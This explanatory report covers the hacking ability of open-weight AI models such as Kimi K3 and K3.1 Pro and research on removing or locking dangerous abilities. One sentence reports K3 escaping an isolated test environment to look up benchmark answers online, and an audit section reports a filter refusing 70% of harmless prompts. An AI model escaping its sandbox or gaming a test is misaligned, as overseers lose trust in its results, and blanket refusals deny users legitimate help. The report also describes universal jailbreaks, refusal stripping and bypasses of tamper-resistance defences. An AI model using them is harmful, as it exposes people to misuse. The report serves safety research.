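The US average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's 32% came entirely from credit for partial progress, as it didn't fully exploit any of the flaws. If it could exploit more than about 7% of flaws like these, it would have had a 95% or higher chance of succeeding at least once in 41 tries.

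Step 17 is also less than halfway in difficulty, because the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge. But K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four hosted US models had done so before, the best of them in six and seven runs out of ten. The agencies concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

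One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate can be useful to an attacker who can repeat the attack. At Moonshot's list price of $3 per million input tokens, a run that used its full token allowance would cost roughly $300 if nearly all the tokens were input and no discounts applied. At one success in ten, each completed attack would cost about $3,000. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the victim.

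### What the comparison leaves out

UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards disabled, so the scores measure hacking skill rather than how much help the public could get. The public version of Fable 5 blocks exploit writing by design. Someone without vetted access might therefore get more help with an attack from K3 than from Fable 5, even though Fable 5 is much more capable at hacking.

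Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card that accompanies the weights, includes results from an in-house programming test with 80 tasks, some of them about security. Fable 5 handed 13 tasks to a weaker model and refused one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards refused ten. Moonshot reports these numbers because the handoffs and refusals may have lowered its rivals' scores. The card lists no refusals for K3 and has no section on safeguards.

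The assessment has other limits, and the agencies call it preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted. ExploitBench covers flaws in a single program, and K3's position on CAISI's combined scale of hacking ability is based on that test alone, so it is less certain than the other models' positions. The range was designed with a path to the end, and nobody was defending it. UK AISI had planned to test K3 again once the weights were public, but by late November its blog listed no such test.

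Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, ran its own copy of K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's long attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of them by the end of 2025, and hosted models began to do so in early 2026. K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve finding new flaws in real targets. Like the government tests, these results indicate that K3 can sustain a long attack but is weak at the most difficult technical work.

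The Decoder suggests that guardrails on American models may help to explain this weakness. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which means training K3 on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would include few examples of exploit writing. If that is right, the filters slowed the spread of Fable 5's skills as well as their direct misuse. The hypothesis is plausible but untested, and the dates don't fit it especially well. Because of its suspension in June, Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about 18 days before K3 appeared. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models or focused less on security.

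### Where a later filter could reach

Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. That day, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Open weights appeal to a Chinese developer with limited access to advanced chips partly because other companies' computing power in effect becomes part of the model's distribution system (Scientific American, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). But each of those companies decides for itself which guardrails to run.

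An audit from August shows how much this can matter. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared K3 on Moonshot's service, where a filter was active, with the official weights on the servers of another company, Together, where there was none. On a set of 250 harmless and 250 unsafe prompts, the results were:

| Version of K3 | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
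| Moonshot's service, with filter | 98% | 70% |
| Together's service, without filter | 86.5% | 4% |

The filter also returned blank answers to 93% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions. If it blocked ordinary customers' requests at similar rates, many would have good reason to switch to an unfiltered host that charges the same price. A provider that filters an open-weight model therefore risks losing honest users as well as attackers.

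These figures are rough. K3 reasoned before answering in only one of the two setups, so the filter may not account for the whole difference. An appendix to the audit also gives different numbers for the same test. Agarwal ran no attack tasks, so the audit can't show whether Moonshot's filter would stop exploit development, and nobody appears to have published a test that does.

Agarwal does not say when the filter first appeared, so it is also unclear whether Moonshot added it in response to the government tests. If the filter was already running in July and the agencies' requests passed through it, it failed to stop them. If Moonshot added it later, it may work better than what the agencies saw, but only on Moonshot's service.

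K3 scored 86.5% by turning down most openly unsafe questions even without a filter, so Moonshot had clearly given it some refusal training. Yet the same model went along with exploit development in the government tests. A good score on blunt questions is weak evidence of how a model will handle long technical tasks that look like ordinary security work.

Moonshot's one way to influence other hosts is K3's licence. Companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Moonshot could require a filter in that agreement, but the terms are not public. Smaller hosts and organisations that use the model only internally don't need an agreement, and an attacker would presumably ignore the licence.

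Large American hosts have done little testing of their own. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, and it leaves their evaluation to the customer.

| Where K3 runs | Who decides on a filter | What is known |
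|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | Moonshot | A filter was active by August 2026, but its effect on attack tasks is unknown |
| Another company's service | That company | Together's version had no filter in Agarwal's test |
| A private copy | Whoever runs it | Moonshot can neither see how people use it nor change it |

Refusal training is included in the downloaded weights, but it offers little protection. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, May 2026) reported that testers had removed a downloadable model's refusals in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. That model was far smaller than K3, so altering K3 would take bigger machines. For hacking, an attacker might not need to remove K3's refusals, since they did not hinder the agencies.

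K3's size is a more practical obstacle. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and the model card for Dell customers lists a data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips as the compatible machine. Hobbyists can't run K3 at home, so many low-skilled attackers would have to use a commercial host, where filters and account bans could still stop them. State hackers and well-funded criminals can rent or steal the computing power they need. Filters on hosted versions of K3 are therefore worth having, but they mostly stop the attackers who would have done less damage.

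### Trying to take copies down

A website that distributes weights can also act after release. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), Stokel-Walker reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their guardrails removed. The site prohibits models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. In early October it removed an altered version of another Chinese model, which the uploader had openly advertised for attacks. In November thousands of altered models were still available, including others from the same uploader, one of them based on K3's successor.

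The people who share these models argue that removing refusals doesn't prove bad intent, and a security researcher might well want a model that answers every question. But Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, says a determined criminal altering a model is different from a website handing out altered copies to everyone.

Taking a model down or releasing a safer successor doesn't affect the copies people already have. In October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which it had trained without hacking material, but everyone who had K3 could keep using it.

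### The case for open release

The strongest evidence for the benefits of open weights is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the breach, when guardrails on hosted models had hindered its work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists other benefits. Users can adapt an open model to their own work, some kinds of safety research require access to the weights, and no provider can change or withdraw the model. The last benefit would have mattered to customers who lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June.

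Moonshot makes a related argument, that open-weight models can improve security by letting more organisations check their own software, according to a Reuters report recounted in InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). This would mainly help small defenders without vetted access to hosted models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "open-source models that are excellent should be used." Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and has since moved to buy Hugging Face.

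K3's weaknesses also support the decision to release it. K3 produced no complete browser exploit on ExploitBench, so guardrails would have made no difference there to an attacker who wanted one. In the formula for added harm, K3's *p* was close to 1, but *h − h₀* was modest because GLM-5.2 was already available and could do much of the same work. The improvement from step 11 to step 17 and the one completed run are a fair measure of what K3 added on the range.

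Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open models had made the dispute over restricting Anthropic's models irrelevant. The K3 results a month later suggest that this was premature. The leading US models fully exploited about half the flaws on ExploitBench, while K3 fully exploited none, so restricting the hosted models still kept attackers from a capability they could not get by downloading K3.

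That may not remain true for long. UK AISI regards the lag between hosted and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best hosted models to fix their systems before attackers get similar skills without guardrails. The lag was four to seven months by the summer of 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that in September Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. This figure isn't directly comparable with K3's zero on ExploitBench, because the tests were different, but it suggests that K3's lack of skill provided only short-lived protection.

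### A decision nobody can reverse

Anthropic could change Fable 5's filters for every user within weeks of the Amazon bypass, but nobody can do that for copies of K3 on private machines. This is why UK AISI describes the release of a highly capable open-weight model as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The risk from a given copy changes over time. Software makers will fix many of the flaws that K3 can exploit, which should make it less useful against well-kept systems. But K3 did best in testing against small, badly defended networks, and organisations with such networks tend to be slow to install fixes. A copy's owners can also train it further or give it better tools, so it could exceed its July scores.

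Governments can't do much about it afterwards either. Just Security's article favours a hard line on Chinese AI companies but predicts that rushing to ban their models would fail, because a ban can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It proposes that the government test the models, set standards and then, where the evidence supports it, stop American companies from hosting them. This would affect the hosts that less capable attackers depend on, but it would also take K3 away from defenders who can't run it themselves.

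Developers might eventually build safeguards that keep working in a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) supports more research on these safeguards but concedes that they will resist only some degree of tampering and that companies currently have little incentive to develop them.

Taken alone, K3 may well help defenders more than it does harm, although nobody has measured either effect. K3 was weaker than the hosted models, and a similar though less capable model was already public. But the same argument would have justified releasing GLM-5.2 earlier, and it will justify releasing the next model too, since K3 is now part of the baseline. The small increases in risk that Bengio and colleagues warn about add up in this way.

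Developers therefore need to act on test results before they release the weights. The government assessment of K3 appeared only four days before the release, too late for Moonshot to retrain the model without missing its date. Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Z.ai could still have changed its mind about the release during that time, although the delay did not make the released copies any safer and two weeks is not long to repair software that attackers might target.

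## Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving hacking material out of training

On 23 October 2026, less than three months after publishing K3's weights, Moonshot launched its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its own services and announced that it had left material about cyberattacks out of the model's training. It published the weights on 4 November. Data filtering suits open weights better than a filter on a server does, because a skill the model never learned is also missing from every downloaded copy. But Moonshot's own figures show that K3.1 Pro still learned most of the hacking skill.

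### What Moonshot removed

Developers train a large model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a huge, general collection. Mid-training continues this with more carefully chosen material. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks in simulated workspaces, called environments, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

Moonshot noticed that its model kept getting better at finding and exploiting flaws as the company scaled up the later training, even though it had made no dedicated effort to teach the model hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the skill to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning environments. Moonshot removed both for the release and kept the general coding tasks.

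This cleaning came fairly late in the model's development. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro therefore presumably inherited much of what K3 had learned about security, and K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in the government tests. Filtering the later material could limit what the model learned next but could not erase what K3 already knew.

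Moonshot says the model is still strong at ordinary programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores show that a model trained on filtered data can program very well. To find out whether the filtering made it worse at coding, one would have to run the filtered and unfiltered versions on the same tests.

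### A drop from 90.5% to 81%

Moonshot measured the effect on hacking by building two versions of K3.1 Pro in the same way, with and without the filtering. It tested both on its in-house xdev-bench-hard, which *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes. The tasks use real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim and JavaScriptCore, the part of Apple's Safari browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that lets it run any code, and use it to retrieve a secret string. It gets three attempts at each task, with no strict limit on time or on how much text it writes.

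*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's score for an open-weight rival, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.5 to 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% | 4.3 to 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% | 6.0 to 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 9.5% | 9.5 to 1 |

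The same drop can look large or small depending on the measure. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and cut the odds of success by about 55%, but the filtered model still solved about nine tasks for every ten that the unfiltered version solved. The last comparison is the most relevant to someone who owns the attacked software, because it measures how many exploits would still exist.

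In the same table, the model's odds of success are more than eight times K3's. Its score rose by 48 points with filtering and would have risen by 57 without it, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

The three attempts allow a rough estimate of the extra work for an attacker. Suppose that every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, *p*. Then

1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.81

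gives a *p* of about 43% for the released model, and the same calculation gives about 54% for the unfiltered one. The released model would need four or five attempts to match what the unfiltered model does in three. In reality some tasks are harder than others, and the filtering may have put a few of them out of reach altogether. For the rest, an attacker would mostly lose some computing time.

Leaving hacking material out of training modestly reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability but fell far short of removing it. The model still writes exploits for most of the flaws in a test that Moonshot labels hard.

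### How far to trust the figures

Outsiders can't rerun the comparison, because the test is internal and Moonshot released only one of the two versions. The company chose the tasks, the hints and the number of attempts, and it has an interest in looking responsible. But a company that wanted to exaggerate its caution probably wouldn't have published such a small drop. Maier is right that comparisons with and without filtering are rare, and that it is worth asking other developers for them.

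The scores also suggest that the test is small. To one decimal place, all four match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21. A test with some multiple of 21 tasks would also fit, but if there are only 21, the measured effect of the filtering is two tasks. Two equally skilled models could easily differ by that much through luck. The ten-task improvement over K3 is much harder to explain by luck. The filtering probably had some effect, since a model taught less about security would plausibly be worse at it, but the true size could be well above or below 9.5 points.

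It is also unclear what the model lost. The test uses flaws that are recent but public, so the removed data may have included discussions of some of them. If so, part of the drop would come from losing answers rather than skill, and the model might do relatively better on flaws nobody has written about. Models also look for answers when they can. Constantin notes that in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping an isolated test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

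The score of 81% also does not mean that K3.1 Pro could break into four out of five programs because, as Antipov points out, the model was told that a flaw existed and given a hint about it. A real attacker often has to find the flaw first, and then has to reach the vulnerable machine without being noticed.

Tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis fill part of that gap. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports the firm's October results, from before the weights were public. On the firm's Cyber Index, K3.1 Pro scored 64%, compared with 41% for K3 and 57% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. On another security test, CyberGym-E2E-AA, it scored 95%, up from K3's 58% and slightly above the 93% for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for vetted defenders.

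Artificial Analysis (2026) designed the Cyber Index to measure how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities, so a high score suggests that a model can help defenders, but doesn't show that it can write exploits. But attackers also need to find vulnerabilities before they can exploit them, and xdev-bench-hard mainly measures the exploitation step. Together, the tests suggest that K3.1 Pro is good at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They also confirm, without relying on Moonshot's own test, that it is far better at security work than K3.

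### Why the filtering did so little

Moonshot says general progress in programming, debugging and carrying out long sequences of actions makes a model better at hacking even when nobody trains it to hack. Artificial Analysis's other results fit this explanation fairly well.

| Test | What it measures | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long programming tasks with tools | 13% | 67% |
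| AutomationBench-AA | Office work across several programs | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt | Physics problems | 23% | 25% |

K3.1 Pro improved a great deal at long programming tasks but only slightly at academic questions. Its exploit score rose by about as much as its Terminal-Bench score. If most of its new hacking skill came from practice at long programming tasks, leaving security texts and exercises out of training would have removed only a small part of that skill.

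The evidence is indirect, because Moonshot did not publish an experiment that separates the two causes, such as training a third version with the security material but less practice at long tasks. A stricter filter might have removed more of the skill, but Moonshot did not intend to remove it completely, since it wants people to use the model to check their own code. Removing much more might have required cutting some of the debugging practice that makes the model worth using.

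### Refusals in the released copies

K3.1 Pro also has refusal training. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the model within days of the weights' release. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model helped with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once the testers added a short fixed text.

The same text worked in every area the researchers tested, including hacking and chemical and biological attacks, which makes it a universal jailbreak. Using it is also much cheaper than retraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A filter on Moonshot's own service could catch the text, but it wouldn't cover copies of the model running elsewhere.

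FAR.AI's figures measure the model's willingness to help, while xdev-bench-hard more directly measures how good the resulting exploits are. An attacker who gets past the refusals has a model that can solve roughly 81% of that benchmark's tasks. This jailbreak doesn't undo the filtering, because added text can't bring back knowledge that the training left out, but the filtering removed very little.

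### How quickly the loss could come back

Someone with the weights can train the model further on security material and may recover what Moonshot held back. Antipov wrote at the launch that nobody yet knew how difficult this would be, and that Moonshot had offered no independent evidence that its method would last. Moonshot could have run a relearning test before the release, and since 4 November anyone with enough computing power can run one.

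The filtering would count as durable if the released model needed about as much training to reach 90.5% as the unfiltered version had needed to learn the same material. If a small fraction of that training were enough, the released model probably already had most of the underlying skill.

For K3.1 Pro, though, the answer matters less than usual. Even if the 9.5 points could not be recovered, an attacker would still have the other 81% without any retraining. Better tools or more attempts might make up much of the difference. An attacker who needed the strongest open model for exploits could use DeepSeek's, which scored higher on Moonshot's test.

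### A limit that moves

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. It did not promise a harmless model. Maier reports the more specific claim that closed models released three or more months earlier are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also argues that hacking ability should spread gradually.

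This standard is defensible because, if stronger models are already in use, defenders have had some time to find and fix the flaws that the new one could exploit. DeepSeek's score also suggests that withholding K3.1 Pro would have kept little exploit-writing skill from people who can download models. The unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's test, so the filtering may have kept Moonshot from setting a new record among open models, although the margin would have been one task out of 21 either way.

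But the standard sets no fixed limit on what an open model may be able to do, because the limit rises whenever a proprietary model improves. At the end of 2025, an open model that could solve one of Irregular's long attack scenarios would have extended the frontier. By the time K3 solved one, hosted models had already done so, and the standard would have allowed it even though the scenarios were no less dangerous.

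A three-month delay would also be shorter than the existing lag, which UK AISI put at four to seven months, according to The Decoder. Moonshot has described where K3.1 Pro stands but has not promised to keep every later model three months behind. If it made that a rule, open models could get closer to the frontier than they have usually been, and defenders would have less time to prepare.

Developers can also justify their releases by pointing to each other's models, since DeepSeek's 85.7% makes K3.1 Pro's 81% look unremarkable. A developer that compares itself only with others never has to decide what level of skill is too dangerous to publish. Governments could set a limit that doesn't depend on what competitors release. In the week before the launch, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware and restrictions on exporting AI tools that help find vulnerabilities.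 It is unclear whether the draft would cover publishing the weights of a general-purpose model.

The standard's most serious weakness is that it compares models' abilities but ignores who can use them. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September 2026 and had been public for three months by 3 December. Read literally, Maier's version of the standard would then allow a developer to publish the weights of a model almost as good at hacking as Astra. Astra's guardrails keep most of that skill from ordinary users, so an open model just behind it could give the public far more help with exploits than Astra does, even though it would not extend the frontier of ability.

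## Experiments in removing or locking an ability

Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking skill by filtering the later stages of its training. Researchers have tried more thorough methods, mostly on much smaller models, and then attacked those models to see whether the ability came back. They have left a subject out of training from the start, tried to erase it afterwards, made models hard to retrain, and taught models to mislead anyone who removes their refusals. Most of these experiments concern biology or chemistry, where filtering from the start has resisted attack best. None of them shows that it would remove hacking skill.

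### The relearning test

A relearning test, in which researchers retrain a treated model on the subject, helps to tell removal from suppression. The result can be written as a share of the lost ability:

*share recovered = (score after retraining − score after removal) ÷ (original score − score after removal)*

A share of 0 means that retraining brought nothing back, and a share of 1 means that it brought everything back.

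The share recovered means little until researchers compare how much training it took with how much a similar model that never learned the subject would need. In an invented example, a model scores 80% on a hacking test, 30% after an attempted removal, and 70% after retraining on 2 million tokens. The share recovered is (70 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30), or 80%. If a similar model that never learned to hack needs 200 million tokens to get from 30% to 70%, the treated model needed only 1% as much data, so most of the skill was probably still there. If the treated model had also needed about 200 million tokens, the removal would have been real, even though the final score was the same.

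The test is easy to run badly. If the retraining material contains the answers to the test questions, a higher score may show only that the model memorised them, so careful researchers ask about material they left out of the retraining. A short or clumsy retraining run can make a weak defence look strong. Multiple-choice questions can also mislead. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a popular biology quiz where random guessing scores 25%.

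A relearning test is informative even for a hosted model that customers can't retrain, because if many kinds of retraining can't easily restore an ability, a cleverly worded prompt is unlikely to restore it.

### Unlearning and its short life

To make a model unlearn a subject, a developer collects a forget set of text on that subject and a retain set of text on everything the model should still do well. Further training then adjusts the weights to reduce

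*L = L_forget + λ × L_retain*

The first term falls as the model becomes less likely to produce the unwanted answers or as its internal processing of such text becomes scrambled. The second rises if the model gets worse at other tasks, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Much of this research uses a 2024 benchmark called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions testing knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Its creators also proposed an unlearning method, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Several teams showed that same year that retraining could restore what such methods had suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from this work that a few hundred retraining steps or fewer could consistently undo the existing defences. A step is one adjustment of the weights, so a few hundred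 is very little training.

Retraining can remove the protection even when the text doesn't cover the restricted subject. O'Brien and colleagues took models treated with circuit breaking, which reroutes a model's internal activity on harmful text, and retrained them on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The protection quickly stopped working. Those articles could hardly have taught the models hazardous biology, so the models must already have had that knowledge.

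Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, offer a mathematical explanation. Retraining moves a model's weights along a gradient, the direction that most improves its answers on the new material. For a small step, they show that the rise in the forbidden score is at most about

*η × L × ‖g‖*

where *η* is the size of the step, *L* limits how sharply the score can change as the weights change, and *‖g‖* is the size of the part of the gradient that affects the forbidden subject. Unlearning lowers the current score, but nothing in its objective makes *‖g‖* small. Two models could therefore give identical answers today and relearn at very different speeds.

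One remedy is to use the unlearned model as a teacher and train a new model from scratch on its answers. The new model learns the abilities that appear in those answers, but not the ones that remain in the teacher without showing. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the result can match a model trained only on harmless data. But the method requires another round of training, and the experiment O'Brien and colleagues describe used models of at most 500 million parameters and no more than 500 steps of hostile retraining.

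Unlearning experiments on hacking have mostly relied on quizzes. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that an existing forget set, named after a website for hacking competitions, greatly reduced the model's general abilities. A forget set written by a language model did about as well as the one experts had assembled for WMDP. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a large fall in scores on offensive cybersecurity questions with little effect on general computing questions. With good material, then, unlearning can target knowledge of attacks without much harm to general knowledge of computers. But a low score immediately after unlearning does not show how easily the model could relearn what it lost, which takes a further test.

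### Filtering biology from the start

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford tried to keep a model from learning a subject by filtering its training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered data and compared them with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

The researchers first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept most documents that had few or none. The stricter version of the filter discarded everything the program flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the looser version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and kept almost half of them. The researchers trained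 each model on 550 billion tokens, repeating some of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as much as the unfiltered one. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that they had to answer without seeing the options side by side. They showed no clear loss on tests of other subjects. The researchers then ran hostile retraining for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training. Retraining on encyclopaedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

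This is good evidence that filtering can produce real ignorance, at least in small models and as measured by quizzes. The design is unusually clean because the twin shows what the model would have known without the filter. But the retraining used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is not very much. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

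Good training material may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The WMDP quizzes and the texts that go with them cost more than $200,000 to build, even though they contain fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. An attacker who wanted dangerous material would need rarer expertise, though nobody knows how much of that material retraining would require.

Filtering also failed when the models were given text containing the answers. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and supplied the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well because they could still read and use a scientific text. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but every defence failed when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the abstracts.

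### Training a model to resist retraining

A filter can't help a developer who has already trained a model. Some researchers have therefore tried to make finished models tamper-resistant, so that a downloaded copy still refuses harmful requests after somebody retrains it.

One method, TAR, rehearses the attack. At each stage of training, it simulates several steps of harmful retraining and checks whether the resulting model would still refuse. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack will be less successful. Another method, SEAM, tries to make harmful retraining backfire. It compares the direction in which harmful examples would move the weights with the direction in which ordinary examples would move them, and trains the model to reduce

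cos(*g*_harmful, *g*_ordinary)

At −1, the two directions are exactly opposite, so anyone who trains the model to be harmful also makes it worse at everything else.

In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested both methods in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They used two well-known bypasses that require very little computing and did not retrain the models. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. The defences guarded against teaching the model something new, but an ordinary language model already has plenty of harmful knowledge, and an attacker only needs to stop it from refusing to share that knowledge.

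TAR held up better than SEAM. On one set of harmful requests, the more effective bypass succeeded 85% of the time against an undefended 8-billion-parameter model, 73% against SEAM and 26% against TAR. But TAR also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68% to 47%, and few people would choose a model with that much damage. The success rates may overstate what a single attempt achieves, because the researchers counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the bypass worked. However, ten well-chosen variants achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate of the full set.

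The researchers proposed an improvement, ART, which simulates the more effective bypass during training and penalises the model if the altered copy is good at producing harmful text. On a model with about a billion parameters, ART cut the success rate of that bypass from 93% to 49%. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. ART with TAR was the best combination on the larger model.

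| Defence on the 8-billion-parameter model | Success of harmful retraining | Success of the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% |

ART by itself did nothing against retraining, and even with the combination, the bypass still worked two times out of three. These tests used general collections of harmful requests, so they are weak evidence about biology or hacking. They also counted harmful answers without checking whether those answers would work. Still, an attacker who fails a third of the time can usually rephrase the request.

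### Blocking future learning

In September 2026 Li and colleagues tried to control what a model could learn as well as what it currently says. Their method, gradient sealing, works on small units inside the model that behave like valves. When the input to a valve is strongly negative, small changes to that input hardly affect its output, so very little gradient passes through it during training.

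The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model on some forbidden material and records which of its internal gates open wider as it learns. The developer then returns to the original model and pushes the inputs of those gates well below zero, while also suppressing forbidden answers and preserving ordinary skills. If an attacker later retrains the model on similar material, the paths through those gates should barely respond.

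Li and colleagues tested this on the WMDP quizzes with a model of 7 billion parameters. They split the forbidden texts in two, used one half for the defence and gave the other half to the simulated attacker. The scores after 125 steps of retraining were:

| Quiz | No defence | Best earlier method | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 65.4% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Hacking | 43.8% | 31.1% | 30.2% |

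If each treatment had reduced the score to the 25% expected from guessing, the retraining would have recovered about 23% of the lost biology score and 28% of the lost hacking score. If the scores after treatment were higher than 25%, those shares would be smaller. On this measure, the defence worked about equally well in both subjects.

The attack was very short, though. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues retrained for 10,000 steps at five times the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The earlier unlearning methods also withstood the short attack, and gradient sealing beat the best of them by less than a percentage point. A longer attack might reveal a clearer difference between the methods or overcome them all. The untreated model also scored only 19 points above guessing on the hacking quiz, compared with 40 on the biology quiz, so there was much less hacking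 knowledge to remove.

In another experiment, with more worrying results for larger models, the researchers tried to stop models from learning facts about 20 invented authors. When the attacker trained the largest model, with 9 billion parameters, on the same examples the defender had used, the defence cut what the attacker could extract after five passes through the data from 91% to 45%. But a real defender can't know which examples an attacker will choose, and when the attacker used different facts about the same authors, the figure was 93%, slightly worse than with no defence.

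"Sealing" may also be too strong a word, because in a smaller model the method reduced the average responsiveness of the selected valves on forbidden material by only about 24%. Three treated models could still learn from legitimate material, in this case economics texts, almost as well as untreated ones.

### Wrong answers for anyone who strips the refusals

Russinovich (2026), of Microsoft Azure, assumes in *Fool's Gold* that attackers will succeed in removing a downloadable model's refusals. His method borrows an old idea from computer security, the planted decoy. He trains the model to refuse as usual, but to give confident, wrong answers once somebody has removed the refusals.

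The developer removes the refusals from a private copy of the model and collects its answers to dangerous questions. The copy then rewrites each answer so that one critical detail is false but the style doesn't reveal it. The developer trains the real model to give these false answers when the attack is simulated. The training also keeps the model's refusals and ordinary answers unchanged when the simulation is off. In later rounds, the developer attacks the model again, has another AI system judge the answers, and trains the model to prefer the wrong ones.

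A harmless experiment showed that a model can learn such a switch. Russinovich trained a model to output a marker phrase only when its refusals were gone. The phrase appeared in 0.55% of responses before an attack removed the refusals and in 99.98% afterwards.

He then tested the full method on eight models, using questions about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After an attack, 51% to 90% of their answers contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models under the same attack. These answers still looked harmful and detailed, so the attack would have counted as a success on a test that measured only compliance.

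The protection weakened when attackers compared many answers. Combining details from 64 answers produced a fully correct procedure for two of 24 questions on the best-protected model and for 15 of 24 on another, which Russinovich calls an important defence failure. Outside information also helped attackers. Retraining the best-protected model on another model's unchecked answers cut the share of fatally flawed responses from 83% to 30%.

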